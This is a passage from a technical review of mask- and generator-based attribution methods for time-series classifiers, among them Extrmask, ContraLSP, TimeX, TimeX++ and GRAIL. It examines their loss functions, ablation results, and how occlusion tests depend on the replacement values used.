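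The penalty on the mask also has a large effect. In an appendix, Enguehard varied λ₁ on the hospital data, and a low value raised the cross-entropy far more than changing the network did. This may be because the test needs a ranking of 298 readings per patient. If a high λ₁ pushes all but 100 scores to zero, the other 198 readings are chosen more or less arbitrarily from a tie. Dynamask has a similar problem because its area penalty pushes scores towards 0 or 1, which makes the readings within each group hard to rank. Some of Extrmask's lead could therefore come from a finer ranking rather than better replacement values.

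The zeros test also favours Extrmask, because it removes readings much as Extrmask does while fitting its masks. The averages test is closer to Dynamask's own rule, and Dynamask still scores worse on it, but by a much smaller margin. In *Time Interpret*, the paper on his software library, Enguehard (2023) acknowledges that masking readings in such tests can create out-of-distribution data. The library therefore lets users supply their own replacements.

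### Why a penalty towards zero doesn't produce realistic values

The penalty on NN(x) measures its distance from zero and does not compare it with real series. On data in raw units, it would pull the replacement for a masked body temperature towards 0 °C. Normalising the data avoids this by making zero the average, but a long run of averages is also unrealistic. In the hidden Markov data, as Liu and colleagues describe them, the two variables that determine the label average 1.6 and 0.5 in one state and −0.4 and −1.5 in the other, so a pair of zeros is typical of neither state.

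The penalty also undermines Enguehard's original reason for using a network. Take a series with ordinary spikes of 5 and a final spike of 9, and suppose the prediction changes unless every spike is present at full height. He would want the network to fill in the ordinary spikes, which are predictable from the pattern, so that the mask marks only the last one. But with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, generating an ordinary spike adds 5 to the loss, while keeping it adds 1. The mask therefore marks every spike, which is the result he criticised in methods with fixed replacements.

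Setting λ₁ to 7 and λ₂ to 1 gives the explanation he wanted, but only because 7 lies between the height of the ordinary spikes and that of the final one. If the ordinary spikes were 9 and the final one an unusually small 5, the same values would mark all the ordinary spikes and leave out the unusual one. The objective separates readings by size, regardless of whether they fit a regular pattern.

Some evidence suggests that Extrmask's altered series stay close to the data. Fan and colleagues looked for out-of-distribution series on a synthetic dataset and found none. Liu and colleagues measured distances on the white-box series and found that Extrmask's altered series were closer to the original distribution than those produced by zeros, averages or their own method. In the version with rare times, Extrmask had a log density of −22.5, compared with −25.2 for zeros, and a KL divergence of 0.022,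 compared with 0.052 for zeros.

Liu and colleagues don't consider this a success, because Extrmask generates its replacements only from the current series, and nothing guarantees that the replacements lack the information the mask is meant to remove. The copying solution is the extreme case, since its altered series is identical to the original and its mask is blank.

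## Can the altered series be kept close to real data?

A replacement value has to look real without carrying the information the mask is meant to remove. These requirements conflict because neighbouring readings are related, so a value that fits its surroundings well is often close to the value it replaces.

### Forecasting the missing readings

One answer is to fill gaps with draws from a model of the data. FIT, which Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *What Went Wrong and When?*, trains a generator to forecast the next reading of every variable from the past. To score a set of variables S at time t, it keeps their new readings, draws the other new readings from the forecast many times, and averages f's predictions. The score is

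KL(all new readings ‖ no new readings) − KL(all new readings ‖ only those in S)

where each entry stands for f's prediction with those readings, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose f predicts a risk of 0.9 from all of a patient's latest readings. The average prediction falls to 0.2 when forecasts replace all of those readings, and to 0.8 when forecasts replace all of them except heart rate. The two divergences are 1.15 and 0.04, so heart rate scores the difference, 1.11, and accounts for nearly all of the change.

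FIT scores a reading only by its effect on the prediction at the same time step, but a drug dose may change a prediction hours later. WinIT, which Leung, Rooke and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures a reading's effect on a window of later predictions. It replaces a variable's readings from time t up to the time of a later prediction, then repeats this starting one step after t. The difference between the two effects on that prediction is credited to the reading at t.

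FIT's generator is trained on real series before any explanation, and it never receives the readings it has to replace. It therefore can't copy them, though it can infer them from the readings that are kept. If two sensors always agree and f uses only one, the generator can restore that sensor's readings when only the other is kept. Both sensors then get the full score, which is the on-manifold problem that Janzing and colleagues described.

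Meng and colleagues also use a generator designed to keep the altered series in-distribution, and combine it with a greedy search over segments. A greedy search makes the best available choice at each step instead of comparing all combinations. Segments suit patterns that last for several time steps, but a greedy search can miss segments that matter only together. In the alarm that requires two spikes, restoring either spike alone changes nothing, so a search that adds one segment at a time would not rank either spike above other segments at the first step.

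### Pulling the replacement away from the original

ContraLSP keeps Extrmask's basic design, in which a recurrent network reads the whole series and outputs the replacements. Liu and colleagues add a term that is supposed to make those replacements uninformative. For each batch of series, the method

1. computes a replacement series for every series in the batch;
2. sorts the replacement series into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points;
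3. measures each one's average distance to some near neighbours in its own cluster (D_own) and to random members of the other cluster (D_other);
4. adjusts the network to lower the contrastive loss

max(0, D_other − D_own − 1) + (sum of |r|)

where r is the replacement series. The first part, called a triplet loss, pulls each replacement series towards the other cluster and away from its own. The second part is Extrmask's penalty on large replacement values.

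Liu and colleagues call the results counterfactuals and illustrate them with a series from one class whose replacement moves towards the other. But the algorithm never uses class labels, so the two clusters might match two classes, or they might separate patients with high readings from patients with low ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the counterfactuals may not be strong enough without labels.

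The printed formula is also weaker than the paper's description of it. In the description, D_other should be smaller than D_own by a margin of 1, which requires adding 1 inside the bracket. The printed formula subtracts 1, which may be a misprint. If D_other is 1.5 and D_own is 1, the printed triplet loss is already 0, although the replacement series is still closer to its own cluster. Setting every replacement to zero makes both distances 0 and gives the whole contrastive loss its lowest possible value. With either sign, the loss compares replacement series only with each other, not with real series, so nothing in it directly makes them realistic.

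### ContraLSP's gates and results

Each mask entry in ContraLSP is a noisy gate,

m = min(1, max(0, μ′ + noise)), with μ′ = μ / (1 + exp(−τ · μ))

The method learns a value μ for every entry, and a small network computes τ from the variable's whole history. This trend network replaces Dynamask's jump penalty. After fitting, the method drops the noise, so the final mask is the same on every run.

The size penalty is the expected number of gates that are open at all, which is the sum of Φ(μ′/δ), where δ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With δ = 0.5, an entry with μ′ = 0.1 adds 0.58 and one with μ′ = 0.9 adds 0.96. Once a gate is partly open, opening it the rest of the way adds fairly little, which encourages values near 0 or 1. The full objective is

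error + α · (expected number of open gates) + β · (contrastive loss)

The table shows AUP / AUR for ContraLSP, three reduced versions and Extrmask. State is the hidden Markov experiment described earlier. Switch-Feature is similar, with three hidden states and a different variable determining the label in each.

| Version | Switch-Feature | State |
|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 0.98 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.81 |
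| without the triplet loss | 0.97 / 0.79 | 0.88 / 0.80 |
| without the trend network | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.77 / 0.80 |
| without either | 0.92 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.74 |
| Extrmask | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.77 |

ContraLSP does better than Extrmask, most clearly in recall on Switch-Feature. But the triplet loss, which gives the method its name, contributes almost nothing when the trend network is present. Removing the loss lowers performance by 0.01 to 0.02, which is about as much as results vary between runs, although Liu and colleagues describe this as a degradation. The gates and the trend network probably account for most of the improvement.

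The penalty on replacement size still strongly affects the results. With α = 1 on Switch-Feature, AUR was 0.01 at β = 0.1, 0.56 at β = 1 and 0.80 at β = 2. Enguehard's results for Extrmask also collapsed when copying a reading incurred a smaller penalty than keeping it. ContraLSP's network also receives the full series, so it can copy readings too.

On the hospital records, ContraLSP scored 0.127 in the averages test and 0.357 in the zeros test. It led the version of Extrmask with a one-directional network by only 0.005 and 0.013. These leads are smaller than ContraLSP's standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.044, so the tests don't establish an advantage over that version.

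### Is a reading from another class uninformative?

If ContraLSP worked as its illustration suggests, it would fill gaps with values typical of another class. Those values would carry no trace of the original class, but they would be evidence for the other one.

Take five readings that are all 1 in class A and all −1 in class B. The model returns A if their sum is positive and B otherwise. For a series from class A, the replacement value determines the size of both kinds of mask:

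| Replacement | Readings to keep so that A stays | Readings to replace so that A changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, typical of class A | 0 | impossible |
| 0, between the classes | 1 | 5 |
| −1, typical of class B | 3 | 3 |

When the masked readings are replaced with zeros, keeping a single reading preserves the prediction because the replacements don't count against it. When they are replaced with −1, they do count against it, so the mask has to keep three readings to outweigh them. The larger mask is a valid answer to a different question, namely which readings are enough to make the model choose A when all the others point to B. A clinician choosing between two diagnoses might well ask that. With three or more classes, the answer also depends on which alternative class supplies the replacements, so an explanation of this kind should name that class, which ContraLSP can't do because its clusters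 have no labels.

Zero isn't neutral for this model either, since a series of zeros is in class B. By a stricter standard, a replacement is uninformative if replacing every reading makes the model's average prediction match how often it predicts each class on real data. Filling all the gaps from one randomly chosen real series would meet this standard, but the joins between kept and replaced readings could still look unrealistic.

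### Retraining a copy of the model

The other approach is to leave the altered series unrealistic and train a model to handle it. In 2023, Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, introduced TimeX, which never runs f on a masked series. It treats f as two parts, an encoder that turns a series into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a predictor that turns the embedding into class probabilities. TimeX then

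1. trains an explainer network that gives every reading a probability of being kept;
2. draws a random binary mask from those probabilities;
3. fills the gaps with independent normal noise, or, in some models, instructs the attention layers to ignore the masked steps;
4. copies the encoder's weights into a second encoder and continues training that copy on masked series, along with a new predictor.

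For the random draw in step 2, TimeX uses the same straight-through estimator as TimeX++, a smooth stand-in for the gradient. Queen and colleagues argue that soft masks can mislead when the size of a reading matters. Suppose a model's prediction depends on which reading is largest, and two readings are 10 and 3. Mask values of 0.6 and 0.9 turn them into 6 and 2.7. The first is still the largest, so the prediction stays the same, but the mask ranks the second as more important. In their electrocardiogram experiment, switching to soft masks lowered AUPRC from 0.472 to 0.401.

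The training loss compares pairs of series. Write z for the original embeddings and z′ for those of the copy. For every pair i and j, the main term is

[similarity(z_i, z_j) − similarity(z′_i, z′_j)]²

so two series that f represents similarly should also have similar embeddings in the copy. A second term does the same for the predictions, measuring the difference between two sets of probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. The remaining terms are the penalty that pulls the probabilities towards r, as in TimeX++, and a jump penalty.

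TimeX needs white-box access because it copies the encoder's weights and reads f's internal embeddings. A company that offers only predictions would provide neither. The embeddings seem to help. On the electrocardiograms, comparing both predictions and embeddings gave an AUPRC of 0.472, versus 0.370 for predictions alone and 0.162 for embeddings alone.

As printed, the prediction term compares only differences between series, so it would stay at zero if the copy swapped two classes throughout. For example, if f gives two patients risks of 0.9 and 0.2 and the copy gives them 0.1 and 0.8, the divergence between the two patients' predictions is the same for both models. Queen and colleagues say that the copy's predictions should match f's for every series, but this formula does not enforce that.

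### What the copy can learn

A more serious problem is that the explainer and the copy train together, so the copy can learn to infer the class from the explainer's choices. In the earlier ±1 example, the signalling explainer keeps a +1 for class 0 and a −1 for class 1. If noise fills the rest, the n-th reading, which determines f's output, is positive half the time, so f would be right only half the time. The copy could learn to find the one value that is exactly +1 or −1 and reproduce f's classes every time, through a rule that f never used.

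The embedding term makes this harder, because the copy has to reproduce similarities between series as well as their classes. But an explainer that receives the whole series could encode those similarities in its choices too. Queen and colleagues deliberately don't force each of the copy's embeddings to equal the original one, because that would stop the copy from learning features of explanations that f's embeddings don't represent. This freedom may help the copy handle masked series, but features that f doesn't represent can't explain what f did.

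None of the ablation scores shows whether a trained copy relies on a code. A predictor trained on random masks, like EVAL-X, would be a suitable test. Liu and colleagues object to TimeX on similar grounds, arguing that the copy can learn a signal and that a copy that behaves consistently with f may not have the same explanation.

### How TimeX++ works

TimeX++ drops the copy and returns to f itself. For each series x, it

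1. computes a probability π of being kept for every reading, using a transformer network;
2. draws a binary mask M from those probabilities, with the straight-through gradient;
3. builds a padded reference, M · x + (1 − M) · b, where b is the usual independent noise;
4. gives M and the whole of x to a small generator network, which outputs the altered series x̃;
5. runs f on x̃ and compares the prediction with the original.

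The loss it minimises is

L_LC + α · L_M + β · (L_KL + L_dr)

L_LC is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between f(x) and f(x̃). L_M combines the penalty that pulls π towards r with a jump penalty. L_KL measures the distance between the distributions of real and altered series, and L_dr is the average squared distance between x̃ and the padded reference. Liu and colleagues usually set α to 2, β to 1 and r to 0.5.

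After training, only the first two steps are needed, so explanations are fast. On a dataset of boiler faults, TimeX++ took about 0.9 seconds to explain the test series, while Dynamask took more than an hour. TimeX++ doesn't need access to f's embeddings, but its training passes gradients back through f, so f isn't strictly a black box.

The generator never receives the noise b, so it can't predict each fresh random draw. At a masked entry, the output with the lowest expected squared distance from b is the average of the noise, which is the dataset average. L_dr therefore pulls masked readings towards that average, much as Extrmask's penalty pulls them towards zero, and x̃ need not contain any noise.

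### What carries the electrocardiogram result?

Liu and colleagues removed parts of TimeX++ one at a time on three datasets. The table gives AUPRC.

| Version | Electrocardiograms | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV |
|---|---|---|---|
| full method | 0.660 | 0.891 | 0.759 |
| without L_KL, the distance from real data | 0.642 | 0.830 | 0.748 |
| without L_dr, the distance from the padded reference | 0.152 | 0.194 | 0.069 |
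| without L_LC, the comparison of f's predictions | 0.621 | 0.225 | 0.095 |

In TimeX++, the explicit penalty for leaving the data distribution adds 0.060 to the score on FreqShapes, 0.018 on the electrocardiograms and 0.011 on SeqComb-MV. Without the link to the padded reference, the method fails on all three datasets. Its scores therefore depend far more on staying near the padded series than on the term added to make that series realistic, even though TimeX++ was meant to improve on noise padding.

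The failure without L_dr is expected from the loss. The generator receives x, so without that term it can output x whatever the mask is. L_LC and L_KL are then both zero, and only L_M still affects the mask, pulling every π towards 0.5. This is the same copying solution as in Extrmask. The low scores are consistent with a mask that has almost no useful ranking, though they don't prove that the generator copied its input.

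The last row is more surprising. L_LC is the only term in the printed loss that uses the model f, and removing it ruins the explanations on the two synthetic datasets, as it should. On the electrocardiograms, however, AUPRC falls only from 0.660 to 0.621, so a loss that never uses the model still locates the expected answer better than TimeX (0.472) and integrated gradients (0.418), which do use it.

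The answer key for this dataset is the QRS complex, the tall, sharp part of each heartbeat. L_dr may explain how a mask could find it without f. The generator can match the reference exactly at a kept entry, but at a masked entry the reference is noise, and even the best output has an average squared error equal to that entry's variance. L_dr therefore rewards keeping entries whose values vary a lot across the dataset. If the heartbeats are roughly aligned, those entries would include the QRS complex. Whatever the cause, most of the score on this dataset can't be evidence about what f used.

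The ablations also lack the most informative comparison, a run of f directly on the padded reference with the same explainer and no generator. Without it, readers can't tell from the published results how much the generator adds.

### Can the generator pass on what the mask hides?

The generator receives every reading, including the ones that the mask removes, so it can lower the loss by restoring a masked reading. In the ±1 example, suppose the generator restores the n-th reading whenever the mask removes it and outputs the average, 0, for every other masked reading. Then f always returns the original class, so L_LC is zero.

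To keep the sums simple, assume that the penalty towards r is averaged over readings, as L_dr is, and leave out L_KL and the jump penalty. With α = 2, β = 1 and r = 0.5, the part of the loss that depends on one reading's π is proportional to

2 · KL(π ‖ 0.5) + (1 − π) · c

where c is the expected squared distance from the reference when the mask removes the reading. This is lowest at π = 1 / (1 + exp(−c/2)). Add one irrelevant reading that is +2 or −2 with equal probability, and the mask values are:

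| Reading | c | π |
|---|---|---|
| the n-th, which decides the class and which the generator restores | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.73 |
| other ±1 readings | 1 | 0.62 |
| the irrelevant ±2 reading | 4 | 0.88 |

Always keeping the n-th reading would add 1.39 to this part of the loss, whereas restoring it adds 0.76, so minimising the loss favours leaking information. The decisive reading still shows up in the mask because restoring it adds to the loss, and it ranks above the other ±1 readings. But the irrelevant reading with the larger spread ranks first, although f does not depend on it.

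A generator can also leak information in small amounts. Moving a masked value a tenth of the way from the average back to the original adds only a hundredth of the penalty for full restoration, because L_dr squares the distance. Extrmask's penalty, which uses absolute values, would add a tenth. Under L_dr, many small shifts spread over a long series could therefore add up to only a small penalty, and a sensitive network might respond to them. The generator in TimeX++ is small, with a single hidden layer, which limits how accurately it can copy a long series, but it needs far less capacity to pass on the class.

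None of this shows that the trained generators leak. A simple check is to hold the mask and the kept readings fixed, replace the masked readings in the generator's input with those of another series, and see whether x̃ changes. If it does, the generator is using the masked readings. Giving the generator only M and M · x would prevent this, though the choice of mask could still reveal the class.

The table sets out how the approaches differ.

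| Method | What fills the gaps | What is meant to keep it plausible | Does the filler receive the masked readings? | Access to f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT, WinIT | draws from a forecasting network | training on real series | no | predictions |
| ContraLSP | network trained with the mask | pull towards another cluster of replacements | yes | gradients |
| TimeX | noise, or attention masking | nothing; a retrained copy handles the result | no | weights and embeddings |
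| TimeX++ | generator trained with the mask | distances from real data and the padded reference | yes | gradients |

### Does the 2026 version eliminate the problem?

The distribution penalty in TimeX++ raises the loss for unrealistic series but does not rule them out, although Zheng and colleagues state that it "mathematically eliminates the OOD [out-of-distribution] problem". The optimiser can leave a series some distance from the data if doing so lowers another part of the loss. L_dr also pulls the altered series towards a noise-padded series that Liu and colleagues had themselves judged unrealistic. The measured KL divergences on the four synthetic datasets ranged from 0.038 to 0.538, so some distance remained.

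The size of the penalty also depends on the direction of the divergence. Suppose nine in ten altered series are distributed exactly like real ones, and the tenth is something no sensor could record. The 2024 formula averages over real series and gives −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, a small penalty for a method that fails in a tenth of cases. Averaging over altered series would make the divergence infinite. Zheng and colleagues use that stricter direction in their general objective, but in their detailed description of the attribution method they measure the divergence from the padded reference instead of from the real data. A generator that matched the reference perfectly would then have no penalty, even if the reference was very unrealistic.

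A generator that copies every series achieves zero divergence from real data, so divergence alone is not enough to judge the altered series. It has to be interpreted together with a test for leakage, which neither paper on TimeX++ reports.

In the counterfactual mode that the 2026 paper adds, the aim is for f to return a chosen target class. A generator produces a table of changes E, and the altered series is

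x̃ = x + M · E

During training, the method adds a further variation based on a random series from the target class, and a penalty discourages changes outside the mask. After training, it drops this variation, so readings outside the mask stay unchanged.

On the electrocardiograms, TimeX++'s counterfactuals reached the target class 85% of the time and changed about 8% of the readings. CoMTE, an earlier method that substitutes stretches of real series from the target class, succeeded every time but changed every reading. The average change over the whole series was similar, at 0.25 for TimeX++ and 0.28 for CoMTE. Dividing by the share of readings changed gives roughly 3 per changed reading for TimeX++, about eleven times CoMTE's figure. Large changes to a few readings can make a series unrealistic, and the published distances from real data cover only the attribution mode, not the counterfactuals.

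Zheng and colleagues also say that restricting changes to the mask prevents adversarial noise, meaning small, meaningless patterns that flip a prediction. The restriction alone can't guarantee this, since E can contain such patterns inside the mask. Their noise test is better evidence, because random noise would probably destroy a fragile adversarial pattern. When they added random noise to as many as half of the time steps on FreqShapes and LowVar, more than 80% of the counterfactuals still reached the target class.

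They also claim that a successful change of class causally verifies the attribution. But the published algorithm trains the explainer separately for each mode, with a different loss and a different r, so the counterfactual mode may change readings that the attribution mode did not mark. To verify an attribution mask, they would have to reuse it in the counterfactual.

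## How much does the verdict depend on how readings are removed?

Real datasets rarely label which readings matter, so researchers usually judge attributions with occlusion tests. They replace the top-ranked readings and take a large change in f's output as a sign that the ranking was right. A mask method also replaces readings and measures the change in output while fitting its mask, so the test has the same fault it is supposed to detect, which is that the result depends on the replacement values as well as on which readings are removed.

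### Dynamask's hospital test

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask this way in 2021, on the hospital mortality task that Enguehard later reused. They replaced the top-ranked readings with the patient's own 48-hour averages, and the predictions changed most when Dynamask had ranked the readings. Most patients still kept their predicted class, and they note that this replacement rarely produces a counterfactual.

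Dynamask had an advantage in this test because of how its masks were fitted. They were fitted with the deletion variant, which maximises the prediction error, and a moving average with W = 48. A window of 48 hours on either side covers the whole record, so this moving average is the patient's 48-hour average. The optimiser had therefore already maximised almost the same quantity that the test measured, under the same replacement. None of the competing methods had been optimised this way. The result shows that the optimiser worked, but it is weaker evidence that Dynamask found the readings f normally relies on.

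Like Dynamask's own replacement rules, a test that replaces readings with the patient's own averages misses the importance of a steady reading. Suppose 0 stands for the average over all patients, and one patient has heart rates of (3, 3, 3, 3) and lactate levels of (0, 0, 0, 2) over four hours. The model's score is the sum of the heart rates plus the last lactate level, or 14. One explanation ranks the last heart rate first, and a rival ranks the last lactate level first.

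| Replacement | Change in score after replacing the heart rate | Change in score after replacing the lactate level |
|---|---|---|
| patient's own average | 0 | 1.5 |
| zero | 3 | 2 |

For the same patient and model, the lactate explanation scores better when the test replaces readings with the patient's averages, and the heart-rate explanation scores better when it replaces them with zeros. Both results are right, because using averages measures a departure from the patient's usual level, while using zeros measures a departure from a typical patient. Enguehard's hospital results fit this pattern, since Extrmask's lead over Dynamask was much larger when the test used zeros.

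### Means against zeros

When Liu and colleagues introduced TimeX++, they ran occlusion tests on five real datasets, replacing the top 10% of readings with the variable's mean in one version and with zeros in the other. The table shows three of the datasets: brain recordings (Epilepsy), simulated boiler faults (Boiler) and body-worn motion sensors (PAM). Lower scores are better. The published table doesn't name the score, but it is probably the share of predictions that stay the same.

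| Readings chosen by | Epilepsy, means / zeros | Boiler, means / zeros | PAM, means / zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| chance | 0.939 / 0.940 | 0.814 / 0.895 | 0.979 / 0.979 |
| Dynamask | 0.816 / 0.361 | 0.808 / 0.555 | 0.778 / 0.777 |
| TimeX | 0.852 / 0.454 | 0.563 / 0.416 | 0.749 / 0.754 |
| TimeX++ | 0.845 / 0.355 | 0.385 / 0.361 | 0.717 / 0.775 |

On Epilepsy, replacing Dynamask's top readings gives a score of 0.816 with means and 0.361 with zeros. Replacing readings at random positions with zeros does little harm, leaving the score at 0.94, so the choice of readings does matter. But its effect appears slight with means and enormous with zeros. Dynamask also moves from ahead of TimeX++ with means to just behind it with zeros, although both gaps are smaller than the variation between runs.

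The difference matters more on Boiler. Dynamask's selection is barely better than chance when means replace the removed readings (0.808 against 0.814), but far better when zeros do (0.555 against 0.895). Someone who tested only with means would conclude that Dynamask had found almost nothing.

Dynamask's printed entry for Epilepsy with zeros, 0.3612 ± 0.0725, is identical to the TimeX++ entry for Boiler with zeros, and TimeX's entries for two other datasets are identical to each other. At least one number in each pair is probably a copying error. The contrast on Epilepsy doesn't depend on the Dynamask row alone, since TimeX and TimeX++ show the same fall.

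Liu and colleagues suggest that zeros may suit these classifiers better, but the larger effects could also come from stranger inputs.

A strange enough input can also hide differences between methods. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared explanations of a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches of each scan in order of importance and averaged the network's confidence along the way, so a lower score is better. When they painted the patches black, at an intensity outside the range of the scans, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. Black patches apparently ruined the prediction wherever they were. When they instead blocked the network's attention to the removed patches, the two best methods scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512. Blocking attention avoids having to choose a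 filler, but it works only for transformer networks.

### How GRAIL removes a region

Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, give the most direct evidence on this question, because they scored fourteen versions of attribution methods on the same series under two removal rules. Their own method, GRAIL, explains a prediction in terms of regions instead of single readings. In a heartbeat, these could be the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave, which are the parts a cardiologist would name. The method

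1. cuts the series into regions, using expert annotations where they exist;
2. describes each region by a few readable features, such as its level, slope, spread and peak;
3. removes a feature by drawing another value for it from a reference group, by default the normal cases;
4. generates a new region with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, so that the region has the drawn features and joins up with the readings on either side;
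5. runs f on the assembled series, and repeats this for many combinations of present and removed features;
6. credits each feature with the average change in f's score when it returns.

The credits are Owen values, a version of Shapley values in which the features of one region are always added back one after another. GRAIL averages over 128 such orders. It uses the same random draws before and after a feature is added back, so that the difference comes from the feature rather than a new draw. Each region also has an entry for whatever the named features don't describe. With these entries, the credits add up exactly to the difference between f's score for the real series and its average score with everything regenerated. This exactness, which Menadjiev and colleagues report as a strength, follows from how the credits are calculated and would hold equally for a generator that produced nonsense.

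Information outside the series can receive credit on the same scale. Menadjiev and colleagues included each patient's age and sex in the attribution for a model that detects thickened heart muscle. Over 40 heartbeats, age had an average absolute credit of 1.66, against 1.43 for the QRS complex, and was the top entry in 62% of cases. In a separate check, changing only the age to a typical value moved the model's log-odds by 1.15 on average. Masking only the trace couldn't have revealed age's effect. Including age also lowered the share of cases in which the top entry was the expected QRS complex, from 0.575 to 0.325, because the answer key was based on the assumption that the evidence was in the trace.

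### The same explanations under two rules

To score an attribution, Menadjiev and colleagues remove each region, record how much f's output changes, and compute the rank correlation between those changes and the credit the attribution gives each region. A score of 1 means the two rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed. They remove regions either on-manifold, by regenerating them as GRAIL does, or off-manifold, by splicing in other values. Each cell gives the on-manifold score first.

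| Dataset | Series | GRAIL | Dynamask | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth (artificial) | 30 | 0.872 / −0.184 | −0.114 / 0.083 | −0.288 / 0.568 |
| Mixed (artificial, with extra variables) | 30 | 0.921 / 0.219 | 0.091 / 0.009 | 0.526 / 0.358 |
| ECG (heartbeats) | 100 | 0.828 / 0.374 | 0.616 / 0.366 | 0.518 / 0.426 |
| LUDB (heartbeats, with age and sex) | 20 | 0.657 / 0.535 | 0.208 / 0.128 | 0.317 / 0.406 |
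| FordA (engine sensor) | 24 | 0.864 / 0.048 | −0.051 / 0.231 | 0.077 / 0.311 |
| Wafer (chip-making sensor) | 24 | 0.542 / −0.079 | 0.069 / 0.037 | 0.007 / 0.081 |

On Synth, GRAIL falls from first of the fourteen methods to last when the removal rule changes, and integrated gradients takes first place, even though the series, the classifier and the explanations stay the same. GRAIL beats Dynamask on all six datasets under the on-manifold rule, but under the off-manifold rule it loses to Dynamask on three and leads by only 0.008 on ECG.

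Menadjiev and colleagues write that GRAIL "still wins on real data" under its competitors' own rule. Their table doesn't support this, since at least one other method has a higher off-manifold score than GRAIL on each dataset. On ECG, the best score is 0.517 and GRAIL's is 0.374.

Much of the on-manifold lead should be expected. An attribution would score 1 on a test if it simply recorded how much f's output changed when the test's own rule removed each region, even if the altered series were absurd. GRAIL comes fairly close to this because it computes its credits by regenerating regions, as the on-manifold test does. It doesn't score exactly 1, partly because its credits average over cases in which other regions are missing too. Methods that fill gaps with averages or splices have the same advantage under the off-manifold rule. Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching to the test" and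 publish both columns because of it.

Dynamask removes readings with blurs and moving averages, which neither rule matches, so its scores in both columns are free of the advantage a method may get from being tested with its own way of removing readings. It does respectably on ECG, within 0.05 of GRAIL's best competitor under the on-manifold rule, but poorly almost everywhere else. Part of the reason may be that its mask values are nearly binary, which leaves little basis for ranking regions.

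The samples are also small, at 20 to 100 series per dataset, with one trained classifier for each dataset. GRAIL's on-manifold lead over each competitor passed a paired significance test, so chance differences between series are unlikely to explain it, but the tests don't show whether the lead would hold for another classifier. GRAIL's scores also vary considerably between experiments. With its default generator and annotated regions, it scores 0.872 on Synth in the main comparison, 0.662 in a comparison of generators and 0.620 in a comparison of reference groups.

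### Is the on-manifold rule really on the manifold?

Menadjiev and colleagues checked how well the generator fits real regions, which is rarely done for such methods. One measure of the distance between real and regenerated regions was 0.36 for the annotated heartbeats and 2.24 for Synth. Most of a Synth series is independent noise, which the smooth curves of a Gaussian process imitate badly. The on-manifold rule is therefore least realistic on the dataset where GRAIL has its largest lead, 0.872 against −0.114 for the next-best competitor. The generator's uncertainty estimates are also inaccurate on both datasets, and Menadjiev and colleagues conclude that a high faithfulness score is weak evidence of a good generator.

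They then swapped the generator and repeated the Synth experiment on 40 series.

| Generator | On-manifold score | Off-manifold score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.662 | −0.092 |
| variational autoencoder | 0.610 | 0.335 |
| diffusion model | 0.430 | 0.439 |

The second and third generators are neural networks that learn to produce regions from examples. The diffusion model ran with an eighth as many orders, so its on-manifold score might rise with more computation. Even so, changing only how GRAIL fills a gap moved its off-manifold score from slightly negative to clearly positive. Menadjiev and colleagues suggest that the learned generators produce regions more like spliced ones, which makes the two rules less different. Alternatively, explanations from the learned generators may really depend less on one way of removing regions. Correlations with only two rules can't show which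 is true.

Changing the texture of the generated curves mattered less on ECG, where three versions of the Gaussian process scored between 0.828 and 0.841 and a fourth scored 0.723. On FordA, the default smooth curves scored highest, at 0.864, but the explanation was hard to interpret because only 18% of the credit went to the named features and the rest went to the entry for whatever those features don't describe.

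The choice of reference group had almost no effect on the scores. Five versions drew replacement values from all series, from normal cases, from the predicted class, from a contrasting class, or conditionally on the features still present. They scored between 0.620 and 0.638 on Synth and between 0.669 and 0.696 on ECG. The choice still affects what a region's credit means. Credit can measure the region's departure from a healthy heartbeat or from a typical heartbeat with the same diagnosis, and a reader would want to know which.

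The conditional version gave every region exactly the same credit as the version that drew from all series. A region's total Owen value depends only on combinations in which each region is wholly present or wholly absent, so when a feature is missing, the rest of its region is missing too and there is nothing in it to condition on. The generator also works on one region at a time, so GRAIL doesn't check whether the regenerated regions make sense together, and regions that are each realistic can still form an impossible heartbeat.

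GRAIL depends heavily on good regions. On ECG, its on-manifold score fell from 0.828 with annotated regions to 0.496 with regions it detected itself, below Dynamask's 0.616. This comparison is inexact because the self-detecting version is scored on the regions it detects, while the other methods are scored on the annotated ones.

But a mismatch between removal rules doesn't explain every low score. Menadjiev and colleagues trained a network to predict the credits in a single pass, which is hundreds of times faster. An early version did badly on Synth under the on-manifold rule. They suspected this was because it had been trained on spliced series, but retraining it on regenerated series barely changed its score, from −0.183 to −0.195. A later version with a different design and training target reached 0.556.

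### When effects cancel

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) found a flaw in the usual occlusion test that even ideal replacement values wouldn't fix. The test removes all the top readings at once, so readings that raise the prediction can cancel out readings that lower it.

Suppose f gives a class a probability of 0.50. Removing reading A lowers this by 0.30, removing B raises it by 0.30, removing C lowers it by 0.05, and removing D lowers it by 0.04. Suppose these effects add up when readings are removed together. A correct ranking by size of effect puts A and B first, but removing both leaves the probability at 0.50. A poor ranking that puts C and D first changes the probability by 0.09, so it scores better on the test.

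Jang and colleagues remove the readings one at a time and add up the changes. Their cumulative prediction difference (CPD) is

Σ ‖F(x_k) − F(x_{k+1})‖₁, summed over k = 0, …, K − 1

where x_k is the series after the k highest-ranked readings have gone, F(x_k) is the list of class probabilities, and the double bars add up the absolute changes over all classes. In the example with two classes, the correct ranking scores 1.2 and the poor one 0.18. A second measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), starts from the bottom of the ranking, so a low value is better.

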